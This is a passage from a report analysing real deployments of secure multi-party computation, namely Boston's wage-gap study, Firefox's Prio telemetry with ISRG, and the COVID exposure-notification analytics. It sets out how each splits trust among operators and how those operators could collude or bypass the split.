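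The hosts changed as well. Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* lists them as the tax board, the education ministry and Zone, a cloud company that also sponsored the study. The education ministry now had a server it could switch off, so it no longer had to rely on a contract alone. Two of the hosts still belonged to the state, but they owned the data and could have colluded without the servers by sending each other the original records. Cybernetica was no longer among the named hosts, although all of them still ran its software.

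## Computing for employers who would not run a server in the Boston wage-gap study

Since 2015, employers in and around Boston have pooled their payroll figures to measure how much less women earn than men. None of them has to run a server. They enter their figures on a web page, which disguises each number before sending it. Boston University runs the server that collects the disguised numbers. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the city to close the wage gap, holds the key needed to obtain the totals.

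### A pledge that nobody could carry out

In 2013 the city began asking employers to sign a pledge, the 100% Talent Compact. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *DE-ID 201 Webinar Meeting Notes* (2018), signatories agreed to contribute data to a report that a third party would compile without identifying any employer. By December 2013 the pledge had 50 signatories, from the defence company Raytheon to a nursery school, according to *Web-based Multi-Party Computation with Application to Anonymous Aggregate Compensation Analytics* (2016), slides by Bestavros, the computer scientist who led the university's team.

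The project then stalled. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, report that businesses supported the study but worried about the legal and commercial risks of sharing payroll data. Leaving out the companies' names would not have helped much because, as the university's team explained in the webinar, anyone can recognise a listed company from its headcount and salary spending, which are public.

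*User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics* (Bestavros, Lapets and Varia, 2017) reports that a major local university originally signed up to do the study, but that no single institution would accept the third party's liability for a leak. According to the webinar notes, the lawyers worried that some 200 companies and their employees could sue after a break-in. The Council spent more than a year looking for another method before Boston University offered MPC.

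### One server and one key

The team first tried existing software. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev et al., 2016) describes a prototype with two servers, one of which the Council would have had to run, but the Council did not have the technical staff. The university could have run that server for the Council, but the team decided that this would place too much trust in the university. The Estonian IT association had accepted a similar compromise when it let one administrator run all three of its servers.

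The team also considered a survey service built on Sharemind, with servers run by Cybernetica, Partisia and the Alexandra Institute, a Danish research organisation. All three servers were outside the United States, so employers in Boston might not have known what legal action they could take if the hosts colluded.

The system they built instead needs only one server. The Council takes part through a browser, at the beginning and end of each round:

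1. The Council's browser generates a pair of keys. It sends the public key to the university's server and keeps the private key on the Council's computer. The Council e-mails a session code to the employers.
2. Each employer opens the page and fills in a table of total pay by gender, ethnicity and type of job. For every number in the table, the employer's browser draws a random mask and adds it. It sends the server the masked number, along with the mask, which it has encrypted with the Council's public key.
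3. The server adds up the masked numbers.
4. The Council's browser fetches this sum and all the encrypted masks. It decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts them from the sum.

Suppose two employers pay the women in one type of job 12 and 30 million dollars. In arithmetic modulo 97, a round might look like this:

| | First employer | Second employer | Total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | 12 | 30 | 42 |
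| Mask, which only the Council can decrypt | 50 | 81 | 34 |
| Masked number, which the university stores | 62 | 14 | 76 |

The Council subtracts 34 from 76 and gets 42. The university cannot work out the first employer's 12 from the masked 62 alone. The Council knows the mask, 50, but does not receive the 62. The mask and the masked number are two shares with a threshold of two. The university's server stores both shares, and only encryption under the Council's key prevents it from combining them.

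If only two employers submitted data, each could subtract its own figure from the total and find the other's, so the server releases nothing until at least five have submitted. This is a modest safeguard, because if only one of the five employs a Hispanic woman as an executive, the total for that entry is her salary. Lapets and colleagues did not calculate how much the totals could reveal.

Later versions kept the masking but could do more with the data. In *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe Web-MPC, which also handles multiple-choice questions, and JIFF, a more general system that uses Shamir's scheme and can compute more than sums. In 2018, nine companies used Web-MPC to report their spending with minority-owned businesses, and one company's figure was too large for the software.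 The team used JIFF to convert all the shares to a larger range mid-round, and learned only that this one figure was above the old limit.

### What the employers contributed

The first round, on 8 June 2015, was a trial with about 40 employers. The second, in 2016, included 69 employers with 11 billion dollars in annual pay. It covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Boston University's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. In 2017, 114 employers submitted figures covering 15 billion dollars in pay for 166,705 employees, about 16 percent of the area's workforce.

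Employers kept taking part. Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that a later round covered 156,000 employees. The fifth report, in 2023, put women's earnings at 79 cents to the dollar, and the Council ran a sixth round in spring 2025. All the participants had pledged to work on the wage gap, so their figures may not be typical of other employers.

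### Winning over lawyers and personnel staff

Explaining the method was harder than doing the calculations. For nearly two years, Bestavros and his colleagues met with lawyers, personnel executives and technology directors from the participating organisations, with only whiteboards and slides to show how secret sharing works. They chose the simplest protocol that would work, partly because executives and lawyers would not approve it until they understood it.

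The page looked like a spreadsheet. It ran in an ordinary browser, so employers did not have to install software or change their firewalls. It warned them about suspicious entries, and they could correct a mistake by submitting the table again. The team published the source code so that outsiders could inspect it. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the university and the Council still offered training and workshops in 2023.

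Some people still cared less about the cryptography than about whom they were dealing with. Bestavros recalls someone telling the Council on the first day that if the page failed, "I will just fax you the spreadsheet". The fax would have given the Council the figures the system was supposed to hide from it.

Other employers insisted that the university and the Council sign a non-disclosure agreement. Lapets and colleagues considered this unnecessary because the data each partner received contained no meaningful information. They thought a "non-collusion agreement" with penalties that a court could enforce would benefit employers more, but they do not report that anyone signed one. The employers' request was more sensible than the team thought, since a non-disclosure agreement would give much of the same protection if it also forbade the two partners to show each other the data.

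Employers also took part because they trusted the university, even though the team had designed the protocol so that they would not need to trust it with their figures. In Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), the Council's director, Kimberly Borman, says employers hand over their data "because BU has built a data collection platform" that keeps it secure.

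### What the university could have done alone

The employers had to trust the university because its server also supplied the web page they used to submit their payroll figures. By altering the page, the university could have collected an unmasked copy of those figures. It could also have sent the altered page to only one employer and the normal page to the rest.

Replacing the Council's public key would have been subtler. In the 2016 design, the employer's browser gets this key from the university's server. If the server sent its own key instead, the university could decrypt the first employer's mask, 50, and subtract it from 62 to find the 12. It could then re-encrypt the mask with the Council's real key and pass it on. The Council would still get the correct total and have no reason to suspect anything.

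The university also supplied the page on which the Council enters its private key at the end of a round. One altered copy of that page could have sent the key to the university, which already stored all the masked numbers and encrypted masks. The university could then have read every employer's figures for that round, even if all the employers had used an unaltered page.

The protocol's semi-honest security does not cover these attacks. There is no sign that the university attempted any of them. Bestavros and colleagues concede that whoever distributes the software could alter it to leak secrets, but argue that the damage to their reputation would deter them. Publishing the source code offers limited protection, because a browser downloads the page again on each visit and an employer cannot easily tell whether that page matches the code that outsiders inspected.

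The university's reputation would not have deterred an intruder. The server ran on a machine rented from Amazon, and anyone who gained control of it could have changed the page. Team member Mayank Varia promised in a poster, *Usable and Secure Data Analysis*, that neither the server nor "any hacker attacking it" learns anything. That is true of a hacker who copies the database, but not of one who can alter the page.

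SIMAP had similar power over the Danish growers' applet. Employers in Boston would have been safer if an organisation other than the university and the Council had supplied a fixed version of the page. The team later moved towards this idea. *Role-Based Ecosystem for the Design, Development, and Deployment*, by Lapets, Dak Albab and colleagues, lists distributing the code and auditing it as separate roles that different organisations can take on.

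### What the Council could have done, and whether it would have had help

The Council had fewer opportunities to learn the employers' numbers. It could decrypt every mask, but the masks were useless without the masked numbers. To get those, it would have needed a copy of the university's database from a helpful employee or a thief. The team's claim that the server "does not need to be secure" against someone reading its data therefore holds only as long as that data does not reach the Council.

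The Council could also have tried to get around the minimum of five employers. It started the sessions and sent out the codes, and the team had deliberately not linked entries to employers. In a Sybil attack, the Council could have invited one real employer to a session and submitted the other four tables itself, and the university would have seen the required five entries. An employer could have guarded against this by confirming with several others that they had all received the same session code.

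The two partners could have read all the data if they had colluded. Lapets and colleagues argue that the partners had no incentive to do so if both wanted the study to succeed. They also point out in the 2016 report that possessing the figures would have exposed both partners to lawsuits. The second argument is stronger, because fear of liability was the reason no institution had wanted the data.

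A shared purpose works less well as a safeguard, because it gives both partners a reason not to sabotage the study but can also give them a reason to look at the data together. If an employer entered its payroll in dollars instead of thousands of dollars and ruined a total, the university and the Council would both want to find the mistake, and they could do so by combining the masked numbers with the masks. The Boston partners had no conflict like the one between the Danish growers' association and the sugar company, and the Council had helped fund the university's work, so employers had to rely on the partners' integrity. In 2018 the team did repair a faulty round without reading the entries, which is evidence of that integrity.

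Both partners were also in Boston, within reach of the same courts. A court hearing a pay discrimination case could have ordered the university to produce its database and the Council to produce its key. Destroying the key after each round would prevent this, but the 2016 report leaves the Council to do so only if the participants have agreed to it.

### The statewide platform of 2025

Massachusetts passed a law in 2024 that requires employers with at least 100 employees to report workforce data, and the state chose Boston University to build the platform for analysing it. The university describes the platform as MPC in *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*. Companies send their masked totals to the university's server and the masks to "an independent third party", which adds up all the companies' masks and sends the university only the sum.

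In the Boston study the Council obtained the totals, whereas on the state platform the university does. The third party sees only masks, so it does not need to be interested in the results and could be a more detached partner than the Council. But the university does not name the third party, so employers cannot judge how independent it is.

The platform also runs statistical analyses that go beyond addition. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) credits these to ORQ, an MPC system developed by a team under computer scientist John Liagouris, but doesn't say who runs its servers. The calculation adds a small amount of noise to make it harder to identify anyone from the results, according to Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*. In the same article, Varia estimates that 30 to 40 percent took part in the first run. The resulting report, published in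 May 2025, covered the make-up of the workforce, and the wage analysis was still to come.

The law requires employers to submit their reports to the office of the state's Secretary of the Commonwealth. The university's accounts do not explain how this fits with employers sending masked totals to one organisation and the masks to another. If the Secretary's office receives readable reports, the state has every employer's figures in one place, and MPC protects them only from the university and the third party.

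## Finding an outside organisation to run the second server for Firefox telemetry

Mozilla began testing private sums in Firefox in 2018, with both servers under its own control. It did not announce an outside organisation for one of them until 2023, when it named the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). ISRG is the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. Its service for running such servers is called Divvi Up.

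Firefox sends Mozilla measurements, called telemetry, of how the browser performs and how people use it. Mozilla's *Data Collection*, a set of rules for Firefox engineers, says that even Mozilla should not be able to learn which sites a person visits. Firefox therefore reports how long pages take to load, but not which pages. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* explains that if Mozilla knew one site had become much slower overnight, it could probably find the cause and fix it, but averages over the whole web don't reveal which site slowed down.

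### Checking a number that neither server can see

Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh developed Prio at Stanford. Its servers add up shares the same way as the two servers in the first table of this report. A share of 50 looks as random to a server as a share of 1, so each browser also has to prove that its hidden value is 0 or 1.

The servers need to find out whether x(x − 1) is zero, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. Multiplying two shared numbers is hard for two servers, so the client does the multiplication and the servers check its work. The steps below simplify Prio3, the current version, which Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) specify in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*.

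1. The client draws two straight lines. At position 1, the first line has height x and the second has height x − 1. At position 0, both heights are random.
2. The client multiplies the two lines, which gives a curve. At position 1 the curve's height is x(x − 1), which is zero if x is 0 or 1.
3. The client splits the numbers that describe the lines and the curve into shares, and sends one set to each server.
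4. The servers choose a random position other than 1, which the client could not have predicted. Each calculates its shares of the three heights there, using only addition and multiplication by known numbers. They combine these shares and check that the heights of the two lines multiply to the height of the curve. They also check that the curve is at zero at position 1.

Suppose the random heights at position 0 are 20 and 5, and the servers choose position 10. In arithmetic modulo 97, they see this:

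| | Honest client, x = 1 | Cheating client, x = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First line at position 10 | 24 | 29 |
| Second line at position 10 | 52 | 57 |
| Product of these two heights | 84 | 4 |
| Client's curve at position 10 | 84 | 45 |
| Client's curve at position 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cheating client changed its curve to equal zero at position 1, so it no longer matched the product of the lines. A false curve of this kind can match the true one at two positions at most. With 96 positions to choose from, the cheat succeeds at most 2 times in 96. Real systems use a far larger modulus, which makes the chance negligible.

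The servers learn nothing about x from the 24 and the 52, because the random heights at position 0 disguise them. The servers never choose position 1, because the first line's height there would be x.

The proof shows only that a value is allowed, not that it is true. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a person who spent 30 seconds on a task. The person's device can still report 60 seconds if the limit is 60, but it can't report a million.

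Both servers must be honest for the total to be correct, although secrecy requires only one honest server. A dishonest server can misstate its own total, or send a false height during the check so that an honest report looks invalid. It can also tell a colluding client how to predict the random position, which lets the client build a false curve that passes the check.

### From the browser to a total

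The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) defines the messages for running Prio between two aggregators, a Leader that coordinates the work and a Helper that assists. The organisation that wants the result acts as the Collector and may also run one of the aggregators. Geoghegan and colleagues kept the Helper's job light, which makes it easier to ask an outside organisation to take it on.

In the upload phase, the browser encrypts one share for the Leader and the other for the Helper. It sends both to the Leader, which forwards the Helper's share but cannot read it. Each report carries a random ID so the servers can reject duplicates.

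In the aggregation phase, the Leader groups the reports into jobs, and the two servers jointly check each report's proof. Each server then adds its shares of the valid reports to a running total for a batch, such as all reports from one day.

In the collection phase, the Collector asks for a batch, receives one total from each server and adds the two. A batch must contain a minimum number of reports before the servers release it. They release each batch only once and refuse any later reports for it. Otherwise the Collector could fetch the total before and after a late report and subtract to find the late value.

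A minimum batch size does not stop a Sybil attack. *Combining Privacy Preserving Telemetry with Differential Privacy* (Cook, 2024) uses a minimum of 100 in an example, and an attacker who controlled 99 clients could isolate the hundredth client's data. Cook's remedy is differential privacy. Janus, ISRG's aggregator software, can make each server add its own random noise to its total. If one operator secretly leaves its noise out, the other server's noise still protects people. When both are honest, the combined total contains more noise than necessary. Cook describes a proposal by Ben Case and Martin Thomson in which the two servers would generate the noise jointly through coin flips and add it only once.

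Mozilla's rules for engineers describe this noise as an automatic part of DAP that shrinks as the sample grows. In Janus, however, whoever creates a task chooses whether to add it. The amount of noise depends on the kind of question and on epsilon, the chosen level of protection, not on the number of people. To judge a particular Firefox measurement, a user would need to know its epsilon and minimum batch size.

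DAP was still a draft in late 2026. According to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla began work on it in February 2021. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, adopted it in March 2022 and planned to send it for approval by December 2023. Draft 20 came out on 21 October 2026. The working group had reached consensus by then, but the draft was still waiting for a write-up and for another document it depends on.

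The long drafting process makes things harder for operators because both servers and the browser have to use compatible versions. *Preparing for Our First Subscribers & New Funding* (Aas, 2023) reports that in August 2023 Divvi Up was running two drafts and planned to settle on a third for longer use. A 2025 copy of Mozilla's browser code still uploaded reports with a web command that draft 10 had replaced.

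### Five years with one operator

Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) describes the first trial, in Nightly, the test version of Firefox. The browser used Prio to send harmless data that it was already sending in the ordinary way, so that engineers could compare the results. They gathered over 3 million values in six weeks. The two sets of figures matched perfectly after the engineers fixed a fault that had produced bogus results.

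The second trial, Origin Telemetry, collected more sensitive data. Firefox was about to block known trackers by default, and Mozilla expected some of them to look for ways around the blocklist. Mozilla wanted to count the sites where each blocking rule was active and the sites where it was switched off to keep them working. According to Mozilla's *Next steps in privacy-preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2019), the trial was limited to 1 percent of Nightly users. An entry in Mozilla's bug tracker gives a further limit of 0.14 percent of those users' page views.

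Mozilla ran both servers in both trials, so the split did not protect anyone from Mozilla. Mozilla said so openly and limited the trials to people who had chosen a test version. It promised that an independent party would run one of the servers before the system went into ordinary use.

Meanwhile, in 2020, ISRG built a Prio service to measure how well Covid-19 exposure-notification apps worked, and later renamed it Divvi Up. For Firefox telemetry, Divvi Up runs one aggregator and Mozilla runs the other. Both send their totals to Mozilla, which adds them up (Pitman 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*).

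Divvi Up's first production user had the same arrangement. Horizontal, a non-profit with a team of ten, makes Tella, an app for documenting human rights violations. Fernelius and Cook (2023), in *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders*, report that Horizontal had gone four years without usage figures. Its founder, Raphael Mimoun, says of user data that "if it exists, it's a risk". Horizontal ran the second server itself, which shows that a small organisation can run one of the two DAP servers, but in 2023 it needed close help from ISRG's engineers to set up the system.

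By July 2026 Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports, with peaks above 450 million in a week, according to Jones and Geoghegan. These figures cover all its users, not only Firefox, and one browser can send many reports. The two engineers say Divvi Up has been in production for more than three years. That probably includes earlier trials, because ISRG announced its first production user, Horizontal, only in October 2023.

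Mozilla's experience fits ISRG's view that finding an independent second operator was the hardest barrier. Mozilla's system was computing correct sums in 2018, but an outside partner didn't join until 2023. The delay also had other causes, as engineers spent part of those years designing the DAP protocol and writing new software for it. ISRG also has a reason to stress this barrier, because its Divvi Up service is meant to remove it.

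STAR, a design from the browser maker Brave, needs outside partners for a different job. A single server collects encrypted answers and can read an answer only once enough browsers have sent the same one. An outside server helps each browser make its encryption key without seeing the answer, and a relay hides where the message came from. The outside server does not have to store or add up anyone's data. But if it colluded with the collecting server, the two could guess likely answers and test each guess. STAR suits questions whose answers nobody can list in advance, such as which web addresses often cause crashes, while Prio3 needs a list of possible answers, or a range of numbers, from the start.

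### What is public about the two servers

Anyone who wants to assess the arrangement for Firefox can learn who the operators are, but not much about how they work.

| | ISRG's server | Mozilla's server |
|---|---|---|
| DAP role | Divvi Up is "often" the Leader; the 2023 announcements do not say whether it is for Firefox | Helper, if ISRG is the Leader |
| Cloud | "Commodity cloud", provider not named | Not named in the announcements |
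| Software | Janus | Not named in the announcements |
| Stated safeguard | ISRG's reputation | Mozilla's own data rules |

Mozilla's data rules add to the confusion by stating that "Firefox's DAP node is operated by ISRG". Because DAP needs two aggregators, a reader could conclude that ISRG runs both. Pitman's account shows that it did not run both, at least in 2023.

The choice of Leader matters because browsers upload their reports to it. Unless a relay sits in between, the Leader sees each browser's network address and learns who took part and when, but not what they reported. Mozilla's browser code supports such a relay but does not require one. The code reads the Leader's address from a Firefox preference, so a technically skilled user can look it up.

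The choice of cloud provider matters because one that hosts both servers might be able to access both sets of shares. Geoghegan and colleagues list "infrastructure diversity" among the draft standard's security considerations. Divvi Up publishes ready-made copies of Janus in a Google software registry, but this doesn't show where ISRG runs its own server.

If Mozilla also runs Janus, a flaw in Janus would affect both servers, and ISRG would be supplying the software for the server that is supposed to be separate from its own. Janus is open source and follows DAP, a public specification, so the second operator can instead write its own aggregator that works with ISRG's. Writing one takes far more effort than installing Janus.

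In its 2023 announcement, Mozilla relies on reputation, arguing that ISRG would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla tried to persuade it to cheat. The announcement does not mention a contract, penalties or an audit. ISRG's organisation-wide *Privacy Policy* allows it to respond to a subpoena by disclosing personal information it possesses. Both organisations are American, so US authorities could demand the shares from each.

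### What Mozilla could still do alone

Mozilla could bypass ISRG by changing the browser. Firefox takes both servers' public keys from its preferences, and Mozilla sets the defaults. Mozilla could therefore replace ISRG's key with one of its own and redirect the reports to a server it controls. A test in the code compares the browser's keys with those the servers advertise, but it takes the servers' addresses from the same preferences, so it would not detect a change to both the key and the address.

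There is no sign that Mozilla has done any of this, and it would be riskier than altering the web page in the Boston study. Firefox's source code is public, and outsiders can examine the copy installed on their own computers. An attack on all users would leave evidence on millions of machines, but an attack on a few would be harder to discover, particularly because Mozilla can already switch features on remotely for a small share of users.

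Mozilla's rules list DAP among the technologies that give a "verifiable guarantee" of secrecy, which is only partly right. Anyone can check in the source code that Firefox splits a value and encrypts the shares under two keys, but not that ISRG alone holds one of the private keys or that it never gives Mozilla a copy of its shares.

ISRG has less power on its own. It never receives Mozilla's shares in readable form, and it does not control the browser. It could distort the totals or shut down its server, which would deprive Mozilla of the results but would not expose anyone's data. To read the data, it would have to get Mozilla's help, break into Mozilla's systems or, if Mozilla runs Janus, secretly change that software.

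### How independent ISRG is

Mozilla wants the data, makes the client, runs one server and receives the result, so Firefox users' protection against Mozilla depends entirely on ISRG. ISRG has no obvious use for Firefox data, and it would lose far more from a scandal than it could gain from colluding with Mozilla, because its Let's Encrypt service depends on public trust. This is a stronger reason to expect good conduct than the Boston partners' shared interest in their study, but a weaker one than the conflicting interests of Danisco and the growers' association, since ISRG loses nothing directly if Mozilla learns what Firefox users do.

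Let's Encrypt also makes ISRG dependent on Mozilla, because Firefox accepts certificates only from authorities that Mozilla has approved. Mozilla could hardly threaten to remove Let's Encrypt, since that would break a large part of the web for Firefox users. Still, ISRG needs Mozilla's cooperation on certificates while it is supposed to be able to refuse Mozilla on telemetry.

The money comes from several sources. ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* thanks both funders for helping to make the service ready for production. Meta earns its money from advertising and has an interest in measuring people's behaviour, but a grant doesn't give it a server or any shares of the data. Fernelius and Cook also acknowledge support from the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that promotes internet freedom. Customers are a more direct concern. ISRG calls them subscribers,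 which implies that they pay, although these announcements don't state its fees. ISRG has to withhold data from the same customers it would not like to lose. Having many subscribers would help, because ISRG could then afford to refuse any one of them.

The two organisations also have personnel ties. J.C. Jones, who works on Divvi Up, previously led Mozilla's cryptography engineering team, according to the biography in Geoghegan and Jones (2026), *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. Eric Rescorla, a co-author of the DAP draft, was chief technology officer of the Firefox team during the 2018 trial. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few engineers have experience with this kind of system. They helped to get the system built, but they also make it easier for one operator to make an informal request of the other.

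ISRG is a credible safeguard against the risks Mozilla most needs to cover: a data breach at Mozilla, a curious employee, or a later management that wants to look at old reports. It is a less credible one if authorities approach both organisations, or if Mozilla puts serious pressure on ISRG. Nothing in the public arrangement obliges either organisation to tell users if one of these things happens.

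A shared service also concentrates the risk. An intruder at ISRG would get only one set of shares for each application, but each subscriber's users would then depend on that subscriber alone for their privacy. Those users include people who document abuses with Tella.

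## Dividing exposure-notification analytics among five organisations

ISRG first ran an aggregator during the Covid-19 pandemic, operating one of the servers behind Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA) from December 2020 to May 2023. ENPA gave health authorities statistics on the phone alerts that Apple and Google had built. Apple, Google, the US National Cancer Institute and MITRE, a non-profit with a federally funded health research centre, ran the other servers.

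### Alerts that nobody could count

A phone with the alerts switched on exchanged random codes over Bluetooth with other phones nearby. People who tested positive could choose to publish the codes their phone had sent over the previous 14 days. Other phones regularly downloaded the published codes and compared them with the ones they had received. If the owner had been close enough to an infected person for long enough, the phone displayed an alert. Each phone did this matching itself, so no server learned who had received an alert.

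Health authorities could not tell how well exposure notification worked. *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA* (Hankus, 2023) lists "too much privacy" among the drawbacks they saw. Each authority had to set a risk threshold for alerts that was low enough to warn infected people but high enough that others did not stay at home needlessly. *Deploying Cryptography in Practice* (Seth) reproduces slides by Mariana Raykova listing what the authorities wanted to know: how many alerts followed each diagnosis, how many recipients later reported a positive test, and how a different threshold would change these numbers.

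Ordinary telemetry could have answered these questions, but a phone that reports an alert also reveals that its owner was near an infected person. Apple and Google had designed the alerts so that neither company would learn this. Their *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) applies the same rule to the statistics. Only the health authority was to receive the totals, unless it chose to share them, and nobody was to see what an individual phone had contributed.

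### The path of one report

Suppose a phone has displayed a level-three alert on a four-level severity scale. It records this as five digits, 0 0 0 1 0, where the first digit stands for "no alert" and the other four stand for the severity levels in order. It then flips each digit with a small probability, as a form of differential privacy. It splits each digit into two shares and attaches a Prio proof that each hidden digit is 0 or 1. Finally, it encrypts one set of shares for ISRG and the other for the National Cancer Institute.

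The phone sends both encrypted sets to an ingestion server, which Apple runs for iPhones and Google for Android phones. This server cannot decrypt either set. It checks that the report comes from a genuine phone, removes the network address and the exact time, and gives the report a random ID. It then shuffles many reports into a batch and passes each aggregator its half.

The two aggregators decrypt their shares, check the proofs together and add up the shares of the valid reports. Every eight hours, each sends MITRE its total and a list of the reports it counted. MITRE discards the batch if the lists differ. If ISRG had counted a report that the National Cancer Institute had rejected, ISRG's total would include a share with no counterpart, which is just a random number and would ruin the sum. If the lists match, MITRE adds the two totals and shows the health authority daily figures on a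 web portal.

| Organisation | Job | What it could read without help |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Receive and forward reports from their own phones | Which network address sent a report and when, but neither share |
| ISRG | First aggregator | One set of shares, without names or addresses |
| National Cancer Institute | Second aggregator | The other set of shares, without names or addresses |
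| MITRE | Joins the totals and runs the portal | Totals for each eight-hour period |

ENPA's ingestion servers avoided a weakness of the Firefox arrangement, in which the Leader sees browsers' network addresses unless a relay hides them. An aggregator that obtained both sets of shares would still have needed an ingestion server's help to find out whose they were.

### Who signed, who consented and who paid

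In Apple and Google's general design, the health authority runs one of the two aggregators. In the United States, the National Cancer Institute and MITRE ran that aggregator for all the states, so state health departments did not need their own server or staff to maintain it. The Institute is part of the federal health department, and the totals went to the states.

A health authority joined by signing a data-use agreement with MITRE and could then decide whether to share its figures with anyone else. Its residents still had to opt in on their phones and could withdraw at any time.

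The agreement with MITRE covered the totals, but the privacy of individual reports depended on ISRG and the National Cancer Institute keeping their shares apart. Apple and Google assume that the two will not collude, and neither the companies nor Hankus mention a contract forbidding it. Five years earlier, the Estonian education ministry had obtained written promises from its three hosts not to collude.

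The choice of operators was more reassuring than the paperwork. As with Firefox, ISRG had no use for the data and a reputation to lose. The Institute might have had a scientific interest in the reports, but it had no obvious reason to want to know which phones had displayed alerts. The federal government could not have read the reports from the Institute's server without ISRG's shares. Still, all five organisations were American, so US authorities could have approached both aggregators.

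The Linux Foundation for Public Health, a non-profit, paid for ISRG's server, according to Hankus. ISRG therefore did not depend on the other aggregator, the National Cancer Institute, for its running costs. However, when ISRG renamed its Prio service Divvi Up, it thanked Google and Facebook for money to develop the work, so its funders included a phone maker, Google, from which it was supposed to keep data.

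### Billions of data points

In June 2021, *ISRG Prio Services for Preserving Privacy in COVID-19 EN Apps* (Aas and Gran, 2021) reported that ISRG had processed over two billion measurements, with eleven states and Washington, D.C., taking part. Hankus's slides from 2023 give a total of 61.9 billion data points, 58.2 billion of them from the United States. By then, 16 US jurisdictions and five abroad had joined.

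These figures are a poor guide to how many people were involved. Phones sent a summary every day, and by 2022 the system collected nine metrics. If each metric counts as one data point, a single phone could have contributed more than 3,000 in a year.

*Innovation and Partnership* (2023), from the Washington State Department of Health, describes how officials used the totals to compare types of alert and adjust the risk settings. Elder, Arrouzet and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State’s digital COVID-19 exposure notification system*, used them to estimate how often an alert reached someone who was infected. Only the phone held a record of both the alert and its owner's later report of a positive test. Depending on the stage of the pandemic, between 1.6 and 3.7 percent of the people alerted later reported a positive test.

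From this and other data, Elder and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented 64,000 cases in the state over the year from March 2021, with a range of 35,000 to 92,000. The range is wide mainly because ENPA did not measure how many people stayed at home after an alert. The estimate also assumes that people who opted in to the statistics resembled those who used only the alerts.

The health department could not link the totals to its records of individual patients. Rivest, Schiefelbein and colleagues (2023) note in *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* that the privacy methods made it impossible to answer some detailed questions about how many lives the alerts had saved.

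### What ISRG learned about keys, clouds and tests

Millions of phones needed the aggregators' public keys. The operators wanted phones never to contact the aggregators directly, and they wanted to be able to withdraw a stolen key. The partners used a certificate authority that Apple controlled and that phones trusted only for this system. Geoghegan (2022), in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, explains that ISRG had been tempted to use ordinary website certificates. The rules did not expressly forbid this, but those certificates are meant for web connections, and an authority that issued them for another purpose risked losing the trust of browsers.

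The partners also placed the two aggregators on different clouds, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, so no single cloud company hosted both sets of shares. The two operators could still have pooled their shares, so this separation did not "rule out the possibility of anyone being able to reassemble input shares", which Geoghegan gives as its purpose. Both operators also appear to have used the same aggregator program, which ISRG wrote to run on either cloud.

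One company can have several roles in such a system, as Google did. It hosted one aggregator on its cloud, and its ingestion server received both encrypted halves of every Android report. To read a report, Google would still have needed the private key of the other aggregator, which ran on Amazon's cloud. If both aggregators had run on Google Cloud, Google might have had access to everything it needed.

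Using a second cloud complicated the exchange of files between aggregators, which went through cloud storage. A program on Amazon's cloud had to swap credentials four times before it could open a file on Google's. Engineers had to set up accounts and permissions on both clouds, and Geoghegan warns that any mistake could have left a security hole that undermined the cryptography. DAP avoids much of this work because its servers communicate through ordinary web requests, whichever cloud they are on.

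Testing was harder than in an ordinary system because a damaged share looks like a valid one. A full test needed an ingestion server, both aggregators and two phones to simulate an encounter. These belonged to at least three organisations, which shared neither a release schedule nor a calendar. The engineers also needed versions of the phone software that added no noise, so that they could predict the correct total. Dividing a system between organisations requires time for this coordination as well as money for the servers.

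### What the phone makers could have done

Apple's certificate authority certified the keys of both aggregators, so Apple could have bypassed the split by issuing certificates for two keys of its own, one in ISRG's name and one in the National Cancer Institute's. Its ingestion server could then have read iPhone reports and re-encrypted them with the aggregators' real keys before forwarding them, much as Boston University's server could have done with the employers' masks.

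Separate certificate authorities for the two aggregators would not have helped much, because Apple also wrote the iPhone software and could have changed it to bypass the split, as Mozilla could with Firefox. Google could have done the same on Android phones, although it published the source code of its client.

The certificate authority gave Apple less power over Android users. Android phones also accepted its certificates but sent their reports to Google, so Apple would have needed Google's help or another way to intercept the reports.

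The way the aggregators checked the proofs created a less obvious risk. As in the Firefox example, they tested a hidden curve at a random position, and they had to avoid the positions where the curve's lines pass through the hidden values. In the US system, the ingestion server chose the position. If it had deliberately chosen a forbidden one, the proof would still have passed, but the aggregators would have exchanged their shares of one of the phone's digits, and each could have read that digit.

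Apple and Google exclude these positions in their description of the proof but do not mention a check by the aggregators. Without such a check, a phone maker and one dishonest aggregator could have read one digit from each report they chose, even if the other aggregator followed the protocol. An operator that accepts random numbers from another party should therefore check that they are safe.

None of the sources reports that anyone tried these attacks. Each attack would have required Apple or Google to act before or while a report passed through the ingestion servers. Apple and Google say these servers kept no reports after forwarding them, so a later break-in, search by an employee or court order would have recovered none from there. The split therefore protected old reports well if either company later decided to misuse them, but it gave new reports little protection.

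### How much the noise would have protected

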